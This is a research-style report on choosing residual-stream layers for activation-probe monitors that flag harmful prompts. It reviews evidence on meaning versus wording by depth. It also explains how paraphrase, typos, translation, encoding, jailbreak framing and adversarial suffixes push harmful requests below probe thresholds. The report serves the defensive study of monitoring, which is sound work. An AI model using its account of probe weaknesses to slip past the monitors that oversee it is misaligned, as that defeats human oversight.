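# Which layers make activation monitors most robust to paraphrase and obfuscation

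## What does an activation monitor read, and what does choosing a layer involve?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which contain information about the text's topic, its language and often what the writer wants. An activation monitor is a small classifier, or a few of them, that uses some of these numbers to flag harmful requests or deceptive behaviour while the model runs. The monitor adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that such monitors used about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models that did the same job about as well.

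Developers already use such monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that guarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passed suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind Google DeepMind's monitor, which checks for requests for help with cyberattacks.

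People who want harmful help have a reason to disguise their requests, and ordinary users garble theirs by accident. A monitor trained on plainly worded requests may miss the same requests when they are paraphrased, translated or put inside a story. Its builder can read activations from any of the model's dozens of layers, which do not all represent a text in the same way. The choice of layer might therefore determine how heavily a request can be disguised before the monitor misses it.

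### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information to a token from the tokens before it. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector; both add to it. For one token, with h(l) as its vector after layer l:

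h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. A monitor usually reads an activation, which is the stream's value for one token at one layer.

The equation has two consequences for monitors. First, an activation at layer 20 is the token's original vector plus everything that 20 layers have added, and Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. Computing a sentence's meaning therefore doesn't by itself remove its wording, and a classifier may find both at the same layer. Second, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the fifth token's activation contains no information about the sixth at any layer, and only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt.

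The same layer number can refer to different depths in different models. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, read layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, which is the last layer when counting from zero. Relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the model's layers, is 39% in the 70B model and 100% in the 8B model. Below, "early" means the first third of a model, "middle" the second third and "late" the last third.

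Published usage is looser than that. Kramár and colleagues say only that they used a layer from the middle of the model, while other researchers use "mid-depth" for layers between 40% and 60% of the way through. Each result below therefore includes the layer number and relative depth where the study gives them. Layer numbers can still differ by one between studies, because some researchers read the stream as it enters a layer (as in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026)) and others as it leaves. In a 32-layer model, that is a difference of about 3 percentage points in depth, too small to change most conclusions.

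### From an activation to an alarm

The classifier itself is a probe, and the commonest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. To train a probe, researchers run labelled prompts through the model, which stays fixed, and save the activations. The sigmoid function turns each score into a probability p that the prompt is harmful. Training then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1−p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, but they train in much the same way.

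A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold, and the choice of threshold reflects how bad a false alarm would be. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted error on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tuned the classifiers they compared to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The threshold stays fixed once a monitor is running, so a disguise can work by pushing a harmful request's score below it, even if the request doesn't look innocent.

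Behind every published result, then, lie three choices: the layer, the tokens and the training data.

McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by cross-validation, training on part of the data and scoring on the rest, in rotation. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 (38%) and then slowly declined, but they kept layer 31 because an earlier run had favoured it. The procedure is sensible, but they ran it on their own synthetic training set. The layer that best identifies high-stakes conversations in text similar to that set may not be the best one for unfamiliar text.

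The readout position is the token or tokens whose activations the probe reads. Common practice is to read the last token, but a probe can also use the average over all tokens, the highest-scoring token, or an average with learned weights (an "attention probe"). In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried ending the prompt with a question about whether it contained dangerous biological information, then reading the question's final token.

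The best layer for a probe depends on which token position it reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports results for probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use. When the probes read the last token, they worked best somewhere between the middle and final layers in five models. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were near chance in the rest. Some researchers search over layers and positions together, as in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026).

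What a probe can learn depends on its training data. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the examples often contained words that gave away the label. They rewrote the procedure and filtered out texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". The harmless examples, or negatives, matter as much as the harmful ones. Easy negatives, such as requests for a recipe, differ in style from harmful prompts, such as requests for malware. Hard negatives closely resemble harmful prompts. Kramár and colleagues, for example, include questions about how a famous data breach worked. At one fixed threshold, the probe they selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of the hard negatives. A study that tests only on easy negatives can make almost any layer look good.

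### Why AUROC can hide a failure

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing layers, but it can fail to show how much a disguise hurts detection. The other common measure is TPR at 1% FPR, the share of harmful examples the probe catches when its threshold is set to falsely flag 1% of harmless ones.

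If a probe scores each of 100 harmful prompts above all 1,000 harmless ones, its AUROC is 1. A threshold that flags the ten highest-scoring harmless prompts also catches all 100 harmful ones. If rewording the harmful prompts moves 15 of them just below the 20 highest-scoring harmless prompts, each of the 15 still outranks the other 980, so AUROC falls only to 0.997. But all 15 are now below the threshold, so detection drops from 100% to 85%.

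David and colleagues measured almost this pattern with typing errors. They trained a linear probe on the last user token at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then added about three small typos to each test message, such as a neighbouring key or a wrong punctuation mark. AUROC fell from 0.9980 to 0.9925, and TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

A 1% false-positive rate is not a strict standard either. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would flag 10,000 of them, while the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and used a version that gives extra weight to rates from 0.1% to 10%. Some papers report plain accuracy instead. On a test set of only harmful prompts, accuracy is the share caught at the threshold the probe learned, and it doesn't measure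 the false-positive rate.

### Readable is not the same as robust

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, one tracking harmful intent and the other tracking a blunt, commanding style. In the training data, every harmful prompt sits at (2, 2) and every harmless one at (0, 0). Both numbers separate the two groups equally well, so a probe adds them with equal weight and sets its threshold halfway, at 2. It classifies every training prompt correctly. Now suppose somebody rewrites a harmful request as a polite, rambling question, and its activation becomes (2, −1). The score is 1, which is below the threshold, so the monitor doesn't flag the request even though the number for harmful intent is still 2.

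Harm was readable at that layer before and after the rewrite, but the probe was not robust because it had learned a direction that mixed intent with style. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this gap between harm being readable and a probe detecting it robustly. A probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.5% of held-out prompts from the datasets it was trained on, but caught 41.7% of harmful prompts from a dataset it had never seen.

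If a disguise changes the activation from h to h′, the probe's score changes by w·(h′ − h), where w is the probe's direction. Only the part of the shift along w affects the score, so a large shift can leave it unchanged and a small one can be enough to hide a request. How far activations move at each layer is therefore only indirect evidence of how robust a monitor is, as is probe accuracy by layer on clean text. Training a second probe on disguised prompts helps show why the first one failed. If the new probe succeeds at the same layer, the information was there and the first probe had the wrong direction. If it fails too, that layer may hold no usable trace of the intent, at least at that readout position.

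### Six ways to change a request

The changes in question put quite different demands on a model.

- Rewording keeps the meaning and replaces the words or the sentence structure.
- Typos leave a text easy for people to follow but can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. The model has to join word pieces together in any case, and Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced that step for English words to layer 1 of 32 in Llama2-7B (3%).
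- Translation replaces nearly every token at once.
- Encoding writes the request in a cipher or a scheme such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model must decode it before there is any meaning to read.
- Jailbreak framing wraps the request in a role-play, a story or a fake task. In one attack that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, the attacker scattered pieces of a question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them.
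- An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker optimises to make the model comply and appends to the request. It leaves the request's own words alone but changes what comes last, which is where many probes read.

Any of these counts as obfuscation when it hides a request's meaning from a monitor. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the monitor. A layer that withstands accidental typos may still do badly against an adaptive attack.

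### The middle-layer hypothesis

The case for probing middle layers is that early layers are still close to the input and late layers prepare the output. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the identity of a word is strongly encoded in early layers and harder to recover later, so a probe there should track wording and become less reliable when the wording changes. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that from about the halfway point a model begins turning the features it has built into a prediction of the next token, though it cautions that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy. A probe near the end might therefore detect what the model is about to write, which a successful jailbreak changes. Middle layers should depend less on the exact wording than early layers and less on the upcoming reply than late ones. Consistent with this, *Layer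 by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best layer for general text tasks often lies near mid-depth.

The hypothesis is that a probe trained on plainly worded requests will lose less of its ability to detect them when they are paraphrased or obfuscated if it reads the middle third of the model's layers rather than the first or last third.

Some reasons for doubt don't depend on results from monitors. The residual stream can carry information about wording through many layers, and Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that wording and meaning were both weakly represented at 40–60% depth. Harmful intent also differs from most kinds of meaning because it directly affects whether the model refuses, so late layers might represent it well.

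Monitor builders have not settled on a layer either. McKenzie and colleagues read activations 39% of the way through the model, David and colleagues read them at the very end, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations of every layer into one long input. A direct test of the hypothesis would keep the model, training data and readout position fixed, train the same probe at many depths, and test every probe on each disguise. Few studies do this. Most vary the layer on clean text or vary the disguise at a single layer, so they provide only indirect evidence.

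## At what depth does meaning outweigh wording inside a language model?

In most of the models researchers have examined, sentences with the same meaning have the most similar activations somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the layers. This fits the idea that meaning is strong in middle layers. The middle-layer hypothesis also requires wording to be weak there, and there is much less evidence for that. Sentence structure and individual words can often still be decoded at the depths where meaning is strongest, so a probe can use them.

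### The older picture from BERT

The idea that different layers handle different aspects of language draws heavily on research on BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of a gap. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight labelling tasks, each using a weighted mix of BERT's layers. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Information about syntax tended to sit in a few layers, whereas information about meaning was spread across nearly all of them. The probes could also guess many labels in the first seven of 24 layers, which Tenney and colleagues attributed to shallow statistical shortcuts.

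Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) tested each layer of a 12-layer BERT separately in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* A probe for which words a sentence contained was right 69.8% of the time at layer 4 (33% depth) and 42.8% at layer 11 (92% depth). Accuracy at spotting swapped clauses, which they counted as a test of meaning, rose from 53.9% at layer 1 to 78.7% at layer 9 (75% depth). They summed this up as surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

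BERT's ordering may not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot's last layers have to predict the next token. If it did carry over, the best place for a monitor would be near the top.

### Same meaning or same syntax

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared meaning and syntax layer by layer in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They started with 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, which followed 96 part-of-speech patterns. For each sentence, a language model wrote a "syntax twin" with the same pattern and an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was paired with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". On average, a sentence and its twin shared only about 10% of their words.

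To study meaning, Acevedo and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each sentence using a different structure, then dropped any pair whose word overlap was 0.65 or more, which left roughly 2,000 pairs. They also had language models translate the sentences into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and a native or advanced speaker checked at least 50 translations in each language.

Some standard similarity measures give weak signals in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so they compared neighbourhoods instead. For each original sentence i, they found the original j with the closest activation. They then ranked all the paraphrases by their distance from paraphrase i and noted where paraphrase j came. After doing the same in the other direction, they computed, for N sentences:

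similarity = 1 − (sum of the ranks in both directions) / N²

The similarity is about 0 if the two sets are unrelated, because the average rank is then about N/2, and close to 1 if nearest neighbours always match. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means the matching neighbour's average rank is about 300th, which is 15% of the way down the ranking.

An activation belongs to one token, so they represented a sentence by either concatenating or averaging the activations of its last few tokens. With concatenation, syntax twins had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging, which discards word order, lowered the similarity at every layer, though it stayed above 0.4. The similarity of paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it did not clearly fall until the last layer. Translations followed much the same pattern with slightly higher values, even though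 a Chinese or Arabic translation shares almost no words with the English.

The right-hand end of that curve doesn't fit the middle-layer hypothesis well. If late layers lost meaning as they prepared the output, paraphrase similarity should fall throughout the last third of the model. In DeepSeek-V3, the clear drop comes at a single layer, so a monitor at 80% or 90% depth would still have access to the meaning.

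"Syntax" in the syntax curve means the order of parts of speech, and the twins are designed to avoid sharing vocabulary. A flat curve therefore shows that sentence structure persists, but not that particular words do, and the words are probably a bigger concern for a monitor. The sentences are also far shorter than most real prompts.

### Subtracting meaning or syntax

High similarity doesn't show what two activations have in common, so Acevedo and colleagues tried removing it. To isolate syntax, they averaged the activations of sentences with the same part-of-speech pattern, so that the different meanings roughly cancelled out. To isolate meaning, they averaged the activations of a sentence's six translations and left out the English. They then subtracted from each sentence vector x its projection onto the relevant average c:

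x′ = x − (x·c / |c|²) c

Removing the meaning average sharply reduced the similarity of paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Removing the average of an unrelated sentence reduced it less. Removing the meaning average barely changed the similarity of syntax twins, but removing the syntax average did lower paraphrase similarity, especially in the central layers. This method can therefore remove meaning with little effect on syntax, but removing syntax also removes some meaning.

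They also measured how much of a sentence vector's squared length lay along each average. The syntax share was larger in the early layers and the meaning share was larger in the middle ones. This is the study's closest result to a depth at which meaning outweighs form. Even in the middle layers, the two averages together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length. The rest could include vocabulary, tone, topic or anything else the averages miss.

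Two further tests came closer to what a monitor does. In the first, a linear probe picked the right part-of-speech pattern for 85% of sentences at its best layer. Its accuracy stayed at 85% without the meaning average and fell to 10% without the syntax average. The second test searched for each sentence's paraphrase and found it among the three closest matches 85% of the time. That rate fell to 66% without the meaning average and rose to 90% without the syntax average. Removing some of the form therefore made the meaning slightly easier to match, which suggests that stripping wording out of a monitor's input might help. Acevedo and colleagues report only the best layer's score in each condition, so these results don't help to choose a depth.

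Much of this replicated on Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The syntax curves were nearly the same in all three models, and paraphrase similarity peaked at an inner layer in each. The peak's location varied more. It came much earlier in Gemma3-12B, where similarity then fell to its lowest value in any layer. Gemma's best result in the paraphrase search was only 55%, against 91% for Qwen2-7B. Gemma's results make Rizwan and colleagues' finding that meaning is weakly represented at 40–60% depth less surprising. A monitor that always reads the middle layer could miss Gemma's peak and read a later layer where paraphrase similarity is low.

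### Where else the central layers come out ahead

Skean and colleagues tested many more tasks, though less specific ones. They used activations from every layer for 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking, in models that included Llama 3, Pythia and BERT. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average gains of between 2% and 16%. But the final layer is a weak baseline, because paraphrase similarity dropped there in DeepSeek-V3, and even a layer at 85% depth counts as intermediate. They also measured how stable activations were under small changes to the text, but the changes were swapped characters and keyboard errors, so those results apply more to typos than to paraphrase.

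Research on multilingual models puts the peak somewhat later. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which correlations between languages rose until about three-quarters of the way through the model, a late layer by this report's definitions, and then declined. Shared representations of ordinary sentences are a reason to hope that an English harm probe would work in other languages, but this finding is not a test of such a probe.

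Programming languages allow a similar test, since the same algorithm can look quite different in each. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compared activations for matching programs in different languages and found that their similarity was at or near its peak at layers 8–15 of Llama-3.1-8B (25–47% of depth) and layers 31–43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (48–67%). The study also trained probes to recover each program's syntax. Their accuracy was high in the early and late layers and lowest in the middle.

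This result is the best support for the hypothesis, since the central layers encoded meaning strongly and syntax weakly, whereas the syntax curve in DeepSeek-V3 was flat. The two results may be compatible, because this one comes from code and the DeepSeek-V3 one from short English sentences. They also use different measures. A probe's accuracy depends on whether it can recover a label, while the neighbourhood measure depends on which sentences lie close together. Harmful requests are mostly prose, so I would give the DeepSeek-V3 result more weight here.

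### Directions that stay put under paraphrase

Two studies from 2026 looked inside the activations for directions that hold still when only the wording changes. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, built 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group had one starting sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For a question about the official language of France, a changed version might ask about the country's currency or about a river in South America. At each layer they recorded how the last token's activation moved, then searched for directions v with a high ratio:

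λ(v) = (mean squared movement along v when meaning changes) / (mean squared movement along v under paraphrase)

A high λ marks a direction along which activations change with meaning but little with rewording. In the Llama example plotted by layer, the highest λ values generally grew with depth, and the paper reports the strongest separation in the middle-to-late layers. Late layers therefore remain candidates for robust monitoring.

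They then split activations into a part along the high-λ directions and a remainder, and swapped parts between sentences in nine models. In Llama-3-8B, taking the high-λ part from a paraphrase hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of 0.040. Taking it from a sentence with a different meaning gave 0.360, so those directions seem to carry meaning that the model uses. The remainder also affected the model's predictions. Taking it from a paraphrase gave 0.138, over three times the effect of swapping the high-λ part between paraphrases.

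Dasgupta and colleagues found a separate set of directions for each group of sentences, so a direction that is stable for questions about France may not be stable for requests about explosives. This is a problem for monitors that use a linear probe, which has to apply one fixed direction to every input.

Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, found similar stable directions by looking for those that varied least between paraphrases of the same fact. In GPT-2, 20 of these directions were enough to retrieve 85.3% of held-out facts. Across nine models, removing the coordinates that varied most under paraphrase changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as removing control coordinates with matched variability. The wording-sensitive parts of an activation evidently affect the model's output, so there is little reason to expect later layers to delete them.

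### Words are still readable at mid-depth

*Model Internal Sleuthing* gives the clearest layer-by-layer view of how much information about vocabulary remains in the activations. Its linear probes predict the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", from the activation at the word's last token. The table gives their accuracy in English for four of the chat-tuned models.

| Model | 0% depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
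|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 86.4% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.6% | 95.0% | 79.1% | 81.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 90.4% | 80.2% | 66.7% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.6% | 76.8% | 59.0% | 64.7% | 65.4% |

Probes identified words less accurately in the middle of the two small models, as the hypothesis would predict. In the two larger models, a probe halfway through still identified about four words in five. Probes identified grammatical endings, such as plurals and past tenses, even more accurately, scoring above 90% at all five depths in all four models.

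These figures may partly reflect memorisation. As a control, the researchers gave every word form an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Halfway through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the real task was only 14.6 percentage points higher than on the control, where the probe was right about two-thirds of the time. This casts doubt on whether the probe for the real task has found anything about word families. It is also a problem for monitors, because a probe can only learn arbitrary labels for words if the activations still distinguish the words. A harm probe at the same depth could learn a list of trigger words in the same way.

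A monitor that reads activations only at the end of a prompt may be less sensitive to wording, because less information about the specific words may reach the last token.

### Why strong meaning doesn't guarantee a robust probe

The neighbourhood measure stays the same if every paraphrase's activation shifts by the same amount in the same direction, because the paraphrases keep their positions relative to one another. A probe's threshold doesn't shift with them, so a monitor could miss every harmful paraphrase even when similarity is near 1.

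The balance between meaning and wording matters even without such a shift. We can compare layers by extending the earlier example, which used one number for intent and one for style. Let m be the size of the meaning part at a given layer and s the size of the wording part. In the training data, the harmful prompts are again blunter and sit at (m, s), while the harmless ones sit at (−m, −s). A mean-difference probe takes the difference between the two group averages as its direction, which here is (2m, 2s), or (m, s) after halving. The threshold is 0.

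A harmful prompt worded like the training data scores m·m + s·s = m² + s². If somebody rewrites it in the style of the harmless examples, its activation becomes (m, −s) and its score falls to m² − s². The probe still catches it only if m is larger than s. The values below are invented:

| Layer | m | s | Score as trained | Score with wording reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.04 | −0.96 |
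| Middle, moderate wording cue | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| Middle, strong wording cue | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.44 | −0.44 |

Both middle layers represent meaning five times as strongly as the early one, but only one of them keeps the rewritten prompt above the threshold. The layer with the strong wording cue scores highest on the original wording, so a builder choosing by the margin on clean data would pick it and then miss the rewrite. The layer that catches the rewrite gives it a score of only 0.36, so it would miss it too if the builder raised the threshold to 0.5 to reduce false alarms.

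Most rewording is less extreme than a full reversal. A paraphrase that only removes the blunt language moves the activation to (m, 0), which gives a score of m². This is 1.0 at both middle layers and 0.04 at the early one.

The size of s also depends on the training data. If the hard negatives used the same blunt language, the group averages would differ only in meaning, so the probe's weights would become (m, 0) and rewording would not change its score at any layer. Depth would still matter, because ordinary variation between prompts could easily exceed the early layer's margin of 0.04 but would be much less likely to exceed a margin of 1.0.

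## Do probes at any depth detect harm itself, or the wording of harmful prompts?

Most harm probes seem to detect both harm and wording, and the training data affects the balance more than the layer does. Researchers usually take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. The collections also differ in style, so a probe can score almost perfectly by learning the style. Probes trained this way have failed on new prompts at early, middle and late layers. But some middle and late layers do contain information about harm that a better-trained probe can use.

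### Harmless requests in a harmful format

Wang and colleagues showed that phrasing alone can trigger a probe. They trained each probe on last-layer activations at the last token to separate one harmful collection of prompts from one harmless one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. A Naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases without using the language model, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. Vocabulary was therefore enough to tell the collections apart, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

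In a more direct test, GPT-4o removed the harm from the harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. A probe that detects harm should not flag these "cleaned" prompts, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them, depending on the model and datasets. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing what they asked for, most of the false alarms disappeared. One Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained to separate the harmful instructions in AdvBench from the ordinary ones in Alpaca, flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts and 4% of their paraphrases.

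The cleaned prompts were an unusually severe test, because many were probably near copies of prompts that the probe had learned to classify as harmful. GPT-4o also had instructions to pick replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". An attacker would want to know how many harmful prompts escape detection when reworded. If a certain phrasing raises a prompt's score, removing it should lower the score, but this experiment reworded only harmless prompts, so it didn't test this.

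Individual words can also set off a probe. The XSTest prompt set includes safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, and Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of the safe questions. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in token-by-token scores. Probes that worked mainly as keyword detectors gave high scores to a few alarming words, and most of the probes compared flagged a harmless discussion of game strategy.

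### Three depths, one failure

Most of these results come from the last layer, which may be a worse place to probe than the middle layers. Wang and colleagues checked this by training probes at the first, middle and last layers of three models. They trained the probes on Alpaca and on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, then tested them on AdvBench. The table gives the share of AdvBench prompts that each probe caught.

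| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The middle layer beat the first by 8 to 14 percentage points in every model, but it did not reliably beat the last. It was about 4 points better than the last layer in Gemma, 3 points better in Qwen and 10 points worse in Llama, and the averages over the three models are almost equal (38.7% for the middle layer and 39.8% for the last). The Gemma gap is about 20 of roughly 500 test prompts, and a different training set could easily reverse it.

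On data similar to their training data, the first-layer probes were right 94–98% of the time. At that layer the model has done at most one round of attention, which is very little computation for inferring someone's intent. The probes must have relied on some simpler difference between the collections, which was presumably also available to probes at later layers.

If training a model to refuse harmful requests made its late layers more useful for detecting harm, last-layer probes should work better on chat-tuned models than on their base models. On AdvBench, probes on the base models scored 33.1%, 46.7% and 45.7%, and the chat-tuned version was slightly ahead only for Gemma. The signal these probes used therefore doesn't seem to have come from safety training.

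### Lost signal or shifted threshold?

Wang and colleagues concluded that probes rely on superficial patterns whichever layer they read. The layer table supports this less strongly than it appears to, because AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so a low figure may only mean that the threshold learned from other data was too high for it. Suppose a probe gives harmful training prompts scores near 2 and harmless ones scores near −2, with the threshold at 0. If a new source has harmful prompts near −1 and harmless ones near −5, the probe misses all the harmful prompts even though it scores them above all the harmless ones. Moving the threshold to −3 would fix this, but no threshold would separate the two groups if both scored near −1.

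The paper's results on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, help a little. The last-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which caught 41.7% of AdvBench, falsely flagged 14.0% of Dolly. If every AdvBench prompt is paired with every Dolly prompt, the harmful prompt is above the threshold and the harmless one below it in 36% of pairs (0.417 × 0.860), so the probe must rank those correctly. It must rank 8% (0.583 × 0.140) wrongly. The other pairs could be ranked either way, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.36 to 0.92. The paper gives no Dolly results for the first and middle layers, so even this wide a range can't be calculated for them. In Llama, the middle-layer probe might rank prompts better than the last-layer probe despite catching fewer harmful ones.

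A shifted threshold can't explain everything, though. The same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained with ForbiddenQuestions as its harmful examples, caught 0.4% of AdvBench and falsely flagged 5.4% of Dolly. A probe that ranks harmful prompts higher throughout its range must flag a larger share of them than of harmless prompts at any threshold. This one flagged a smaller share, so its ranking was worse than guessing, at least among the highest-scoring prompts. One possible reason is that its harmful training examples were questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions, so the probe may have learned to treat questions as harmful and therefore missed AdvBench's instructions.

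When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for more than 99% of AdvBench. But the added question leads a model to assess harm, which it may not do when given only the request, so these answers don't establish that the last token of the request already contained a usable harm signal.

### Matched pairs separate the explanations

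Unlike studies in which harm probes transferred badly, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a stable linear direction for harmful intent in 12 models that also worked on three harm benchmarks not used to fit it. A hundred labelled examples per class were enough to find the direction. The paper also gives another example of a high AUROC despite poor detection, a safety classifier that scored 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

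In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) rebuilt this kind of probe, training it on AdvBench and separately collected harmless prompts. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.996–0.999 on held-out prompts from the same sources. Their AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 when Schwarz applied them unchanged to 70 matched pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same topic and a similar structure, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work such as analysis or prevention. An earlier version of the paper reported a larger drop, to 0.59–0.69, on 163 pairs.

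Schwarz used the original collections to choose one probe layer for each model. The next table lists these layers, counting from zero, and how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one. The third column compares each harmful request with its harmless partner, and the fourth compares it with harmless requests from other pairs in the same category.

| Model | Layer (relative depth) | Own partner | Others in category |
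|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 (34%) | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 (53%) | 88.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 (71%) | 92.9% | 85.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 18 of 40 (48%) | 92.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47 of 64 (75%) | 92.9% | 88.0% |

The two deepest readings have the highest figures in the last column, but depth may not be the reason. The models also differ in size, family and training, and two of them (Llama and the smaller Qwen) had been modified to stop refusing. The paper's earlier version has the only comparison within a model. Its probes at 34%, 41% and 47% of the way through Llama had AUROCs of 0.656, 0.695 and 0.685 on matched pairs. Those differences are small for 70 pairs, and all three layers are in the first half of the model.

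The third column shows that the probes usually scored a harmful request above its harmless partner, even with the topic held fixed. At their original thresholds, however, they falsely flagged 69–99% of the harmless partners. Schwarz then chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. This helped, but balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, was still 23–33%. At the original thresholds it must have been at least 34–49%, because false alarms alone contribute that much.

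The remaining errors probably occur because the probe's scores also depend on topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives a harmful request about explosives a score of 10 and its harmless partner 8, while a harmful request about tax fraud gets 5 and its partner 3. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but a threshold of 4 falsely flags the harmless explosives question, and a threshold of 9 misses the tax fraud. The AUROC is 0.75, because the harmful tax request scores below the harmless explosives one. No single threshold can correct for score shifts that differ by topic. The lower figures in the table's last column are consistent with this explanation.

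How a probe fails also depends on its training method. Schwarz trained logistic regression, the linear probe described earlier, on the same activations and original data. Its ranking of the pairs was somewhat similar, with AUROCs of 0.80–0.89. But it caught only 43–67% of the harmful requests and falsely flagged 1–7% of the harmless ones, so its errors were mostly misses instead of false alarms. Two probes at the same layer can therefore have opposite problems, and accuracy at an inherited threshold is a poor guide to which layer is best.

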